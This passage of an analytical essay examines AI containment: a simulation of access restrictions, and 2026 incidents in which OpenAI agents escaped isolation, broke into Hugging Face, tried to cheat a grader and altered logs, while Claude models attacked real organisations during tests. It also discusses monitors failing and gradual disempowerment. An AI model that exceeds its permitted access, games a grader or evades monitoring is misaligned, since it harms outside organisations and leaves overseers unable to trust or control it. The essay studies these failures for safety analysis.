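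Authorisation reduced the superintelligent agent's advantage in the digital case from 8.6 to 2.8, and Luuk concludes that it slows superintelligent agents disproportionately. Proportionally, it did slow the superintelligent agent more, which took almost five times as long as before, while the ordinary agent took only 1.6 times as long. But authorisation added 41 units to the superintelligent agent's time and 56 to the ordinary agent's, so the superintelligent agent lost less time and still finished in about a third of the time the ordinary agent took.

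The delays may also be too short to prevent a sudden takeoff. The model's time units have no fixed length. If a digital test takes an hour, each authorised test takes 20 hours, and the superintelligent agent finishes in a little over two days instead of half a day.

Luuk's table also shows that reducing intelligence delays progress more than authorisation does. In the digital scenario, authorisation lengthened the search from 10.5 units to 51.5, while an agent with a skill of 0.1 and no authorisation took 90.3. The difference was even larger in the physical scenario. Luuk acknowledges this but still prefers restricting access, for reasons that are reasonable but don't come from the simulation. He argues that nobody could reduce a running system's intelligence during a fast takeoff, and that a less intelligent AI is less useful, so somebody else would build a better one.

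### What the simulation assumes

The ceiling of 9 depends on the skill Luuk gives the ordinary agent. With a skill of 0.1, it picks the best hypothesis at least one time in ten. When he reduced that skill to 0.0009, the superintelligent agent finished up to 82 times as fast, and the ceiling rose to 1,000. Nobody has measured this skill, β, for human scientists. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, and a chemist who picked the best of them one time in ten would be extraordinary.

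Agents in this model also use their intelligence only to choose among hypotheses already on the list. They can't think of a new one, notice that two problems are really the same, or use one result to judge the next hypothesis. They all end up with roughly the same discoveries, and the less intelligent ones just take longer. The simulation therefore leaves out the possibility Vinge raised with his dog, that some minds can't reach certain insights however long they have. We can learn little from it about the strong superhumanity that worried him most.

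Luuk says the tree of hypotheses captures recursive self-improvement "in miniature", because confirming an important hypothesis makes others available. But β stays the same throughout each run, so no agent becomes more intelligent.

Luuk describes the fixed length of a test as his model's strongest assumption. He concedes that a better instrument could make later tests much faster, although somebody would first have to build it and check that it works. The model also has each test give a yes or no about only one hypothesis. Luuk argues that more informative experiments would help little, because the perfect agent already uses close to the smallest possible number of tests, but that minimum applies only if agents must test every hypothesis separately. Sequencing a whole genome, for example, answers thousands of questions at once.

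The simulation's most important assumption for the old-rules argument is that authorisation is a waiting time. Nobody refuses a request, and no agent deceives the person who grants access, steals a password or finds another way in. Luuk gave the agents no way to use their intelligence to gain access. The simulation therefore shows what delays do if agents can't bypass them, whereas critics and defenders of the old-rules argument disagree mainly about whether agents could.

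### When the task is to gain access

An AI may be able to gain access through skill. Finding an unknown flaw in a program, guessing how an administrator chooses passwords and writing a convincing request all require intelligence, and an AI can attempt them with only a network connection or somebody to talk to. Success gives it more access, which lets it attempt more. In 2026 several AI models got into real companies' systems during tests. Luuk counts hacking and manipulation as ways of increasing access, but his formula treats access as a given number.

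What an AI can achieve through skill depends on how people arrange the barriers against it. Suppose an AI must pass three barriers and has a one-in-ten chance of passing each. If the barriers are independent, it passes all three once in a thousand attempts, but if one stolen password opens all three, the second and third add no protection. If greater skill raises its chance at each independent barrier to one in two, it passes all three once in eight attempts. The number of attempts also matters. Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance, an AI that can try a thousand times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Operators therefore need to limit repeated attempts as well as add barriers.

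Luuk argues that superintelligence does not by itself imply that restrictions on access are futile. Some people believe that every sufficiently complex system has a flaw that leads to decisive access, and that a superintelligent AI would find it. Luuk accepts that if they are right, restrictions are ultimately futile and people's safety depends on what the AI wants. But the AI would have to locate such a flaw, get the information and tools to exploit it, and act before anyone responded. This may be easy with a payment system that one employee can operate from a laptop. A valve that somebody has to turn by hand may have no flaw that an AI can reach except through that person.

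## Evidence from incidents and deployment: which restrictions failed and which held

In 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests, so people no longer have to rely on thought experiments to judge whether AI can get past human restrictions. A system's capability, its disposition (what it tends to do) and faulty, missing or disabled restrictions can all contribute to such an incident. The old-rules argument is mostly about capability, but if a model gets out because somebody left a connection open, a less capable model might have got out too.

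### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI agent must attack software through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how both restrictions failed. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, reached the internet through it and used it as a message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran their own code on dozens of its servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and copied some private data.

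The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without attacking the software. But they had read the published description of the test and believed that a grader would also check their method, so they looked for information about the grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the codes days earlier.

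Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers believe the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with a very long run. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to carry out experiments for the others. On 11 July, after one agent showed that a way into Hugging Face worked, the share of active agents taking part rose within hours from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. This was the closest the incident came to a sudden jump in capability, and it happened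 because the agents had gained access to each other, with no change to the underlying model.

That model was not unusually large either. OpenAI describes the internal research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. GPT-5.6 Sol powered about 5 per cent of the agents, and some of those also got into Hugging Face's systems. However, models of similar scale can differ in ability. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and both traits contributed to the attack.

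### Who noticed, and what ended the attack

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to pick out real threats from its security alerts, and that this system flagged the attack. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no tampering with the company's public models and datasets. When they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards held but blocked this legitimate work, because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights that it could run on its own computers.

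OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until 20 July. An alert on 19 July had flagged unusual activity inside its network, where agents had gained administrator access to a research cluster. Staff stopped the test, removed the accounts the agents had created and cut the test environment's connections. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down everything it knew to be running on that family of models. It then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

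By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for more than two weeks. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process probably ended their runs, and they don't know what the agents would have achieved otherwise. Hugging Face's defences worked against the remaining agents, locking them out on 13 July, but most of the agents had already stopped.

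OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent it. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and agents reached the internet two weeks later. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the software service. The managers who handled the crash did not understand that agents were communicating with each other. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route that agents had used to gain administrator rights, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day.

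The timing matters for the claim that loss of control would be sudden. Once the agents could run code at Hugging Face, they gained high-level access to several groups of its machines in less than 13 hours. But the break-in came sixty days after the first message, and OpenAI could have investigated during that time.

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that observers consider this the first real case of the loss of control researchers had long worried about. OpenAI could not direct or correct the agents for several days because it did not know what they were doing, but it could stop them once it knew. Booth describes the immediate consequences as limited, though they could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. The incident was probably a deviation, the mildest grade on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

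### Separating the causes

Capability was clearly one cause. The agents found flaws that the software's makers did not know about and combined several of them, which a much weaker model could not have done. This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can use skill to gain access that nobody meant to give it.

The agents' own dispositions were another restriction, and they held only sometimes. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, but most carried on. Wijk and colleagues found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it tried. A few agents refused to take part, although they ran on the same model as the others. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first dropped the idea.

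The restrictions were also weak. Many agents that OpenAI meant to isolate shared a software service and login details, so a flaw in that service could let them reach the internet and each other. OpenAI was using monitors that read models' reasoning on much of its other work, but not on this test.

OpenAI later changed some of these conditions without making the model less capable. When it gave a model the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products, the model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimated that its current reasoning monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It already knew what to look for when it did this work, so the results probably overstate how well its safeguards would have handled a surprise. They are still good evidence that the attack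 depended on more than the model's capability.

OpenAI's technical report concludes that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". It recommends giving each program as little access as possible, separating networks, checking identities strictly, and using enough independent controls that no single failure lets an attacker through. OpenAI is explaining its own security failure, so it has some reason to present the remedy as familiar. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

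### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review found Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

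An outside company had built all the tests. In each test, Claude was told that it had no internet access and was asked to find a secret code on a fictional organisation's computers. The internet connection was open by mistake, so none of the models had to defeat any isolation. In the three incidents Anthropic reported first, they used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. As in OpenAI's test, Anthropic had left out the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models.

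Anthropic describes how the four models behaved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find the code and came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. It downloaded user records and deleted at least one.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. It then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It kept describing the internet as a simulation.
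- An internal research model entered an unrelated organisation's systems, having concluded that it was working in a copy of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task. The command for doing so was broken. It tried seven more times over the course of the run, and meanwhile attacked an outside organisation that it took to be part of the exercise.

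In the last case, the model output a request to stop, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept it running. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that an AI will resist being switched off.

Nobody at Anthropic stopped any of these runs. They ended when the model gave up, lost access, or ran out of time or budget. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by late July had not noticed anything, but the public repository's automatic security system removed the malicious software within about an hour.

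In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

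The evidence of bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of information from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement about 1 per cent of the time. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. At one point in the incident, the hints raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted against outside systems just as often. It gave up its original plan only when an inserted message stated outright that the target was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated place to carry out the same plan.

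More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to Opus 4.7's behaviour, but a notice saying that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which it touched the company's site from about 69 to 23 per cent. A direct prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero. The original prompts had set no limits on where Claude could look, so an explicit instruction might have prevented the harm with this model. Such instructions can lose their effect, however. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

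The incidents compare as follows:

| Incident | Capability | Disposition | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Found and combined unknown flaws, and pooled their work | Kept trying to cheat on tasks they thought impossible | Isolation relied on a flawed shared service; reasoning monitors were off |
| Opus 4.7 | Basic techniques were enough | Took being able to reach a target as permission | Connection open; no limits in the prompt |
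| Mythos 5 | Worked around many obstacles to publish the software | Explained away signs that the internet was real | Connection open; no limits in the prompt |
| Internal research model | Basic techniques were enough | Misread the evidence, then stopped | Connection open; no limits in the prompt |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Found a password in a file | Tried to quit, then carried on | Connection open; no limits in the prompt; quit command broken |

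In OpenAI's case, a restriction failed because the AI was capable enough to get past it. In Anthropic's cases, the models had access because of human error, and their capability mattered mainly because it let them work alone for 10 to 34 hours. All of the models were still trying to complete the tests they had been given, and neither company permanently lost control of a system.

Keeping a model off the internet would not cover every case either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

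### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested several models on them. In one version, the models could solve the task only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs of this version, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

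Anthropic doubts how far these figures apply to the real world. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet they might have stopped, or they might have made the same claim wrongly, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic's pre-release tests had also not revealed that Mythos 5 might behave so badly.

If the improvement is real, it counts against the idea that more capable models are always harder to control. In one comparison of nine models on replayed incidents, Mythos 5.1 was among the most willing to step back, and Anthropic describes it as the most capable of the nine. The research model's decision to stop is weaker evidence of good behaviour, because when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped again only about 5 per cent of the time.

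Training can also make a model's disposition worse. Anthropic further trained a model on 80 sets of exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The original model and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. OpenAI likewise found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around technical barriers. Both companies therefore have some influence over disposition, but they have trouble spotting every exercise that rewards bad behavior.

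### What happens if models try to hide

All of these investigations relied heavily on models writing down what they were doing. Agents at OpenAI announced their break-ins in capital letters on a board that investigators could later read. Containment may have worked partly because the models were not trying to hide from people, and future models might try to.

Agents at OpenAI already showed signs of concealment, aimed mainly at automated systems. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20 per cent of the agents they studied showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained altered entries, all of them small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. The agents wanted to fool an automated grader they believed would read the records. They also often planned ways around automated security checks, but seldom discussed hiding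 from people.

The two published accounts of these alterations are hard to reconcile. OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues say agents altered outputs in the transcripts they examined. The accounts may refer to different records, but the disagreement shows how difficult it is to establish what happened once agents can interfere with the evidence.

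Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

A model can also mislead a monitor unintentionally. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour.

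Some defences depend less on a model's honesty. Hugging Face detected the intruders from activity on its own systems, without access to their reasoning, and issuing new credentials shut them out regardless of their intentions. Switching off a computer also works on a deceptive model, but people have to know which computers to switch off. After linking its agents to the attack, OpenAI took nine days to find the last running version of one model, even though, as far as anyone knows, the model was not hiding.

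### Withdrawing and pausing models

People can also tighten restrictions from outside. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

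The withdrawal shows that, at least in June 2026, a government could cut customers off from some of the most capable AI models available. The company running the models controlled the computers they ran on and obeyed the government's order, so the government didn't have to outwit the models.

But this form of control has large gaps. Nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded, such as the one Hugging Face used to investigate the attack. Release rules also do little about models that a company uses only internally. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had never been on sale, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

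Companies can impose limits on themselves. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It also introduced a rule that the people on duty should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false. Such a rule might have changed the decision in June to let the test continue. But it depends on people following it when a pause is expensive, and OpenAI can drop it.

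### Loosening review in stages

Other restrictions loosen by design. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), describes the stages:

| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
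| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and that limit stays in place as human review becomes lighter. A physician who approves each prescription can stop a mistake, but one who reviews prescriptions later can only correct it, and one who checks only a sample may never see it.

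The early stages can reveal common mistakes but may miss rare ones. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3 per cent of patients, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 would be about 5 per cent. If it made one with 0.1 per cent of patients, the chance of seeing none in the first 500 would be about 61 per cent. This may be a sensible risk for acne creams, because most mistakes would do limited harm and the state could bring back full review. The same schedule would be much harder to defend for a system whose rare mistakes could kill people.

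Utah already allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. Officials approved both arrangements without a sudden advance in AI, because they judged the convenience worth the reduction in human review. Many other organisations will face similar choices.

### Giving control away gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control over its own future through a long series of such choices, even if no AI system escapes or seizes power and capability never jumps.

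According to the argument, institutions serve people as well as they do partly because of laws and elections and partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to do what people want, and strikes and refusals to cooperate will have less effect.

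Competition makes it hard for companies and countries to hold back, and losses in one area can spread to others. For example, companies run largely by AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and the new laws could give those companies more freedom. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and might even end in human extinction.

One objection is that AI systems that really do what their users want could warn them that they are losing influence and help them organise against it. But each user might still want the immediate advantage of delegating to AI, even if they would all prefer that everyone held back. Another objection is that political influence does not always follow economic usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet have considerable influence in many democracies. That is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence automatically,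 though pensioners live in states that still rely on human workers and soldiers.

The argument also depends on AI becoming good enough to replace people in most important roles. That requires large gains in capability, but the argument works just as well if those gains take decades. A minimum generation time or a shortage of chips would delay the process without preventing it.

The Utah pilot is weak evidence for such a broad claim because it is small and easy to reverse. AI oversight offers a closer example. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them, and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of its automated warnings as false alarms. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine over a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors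 that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They used it anyway because people could not have done the work in time.
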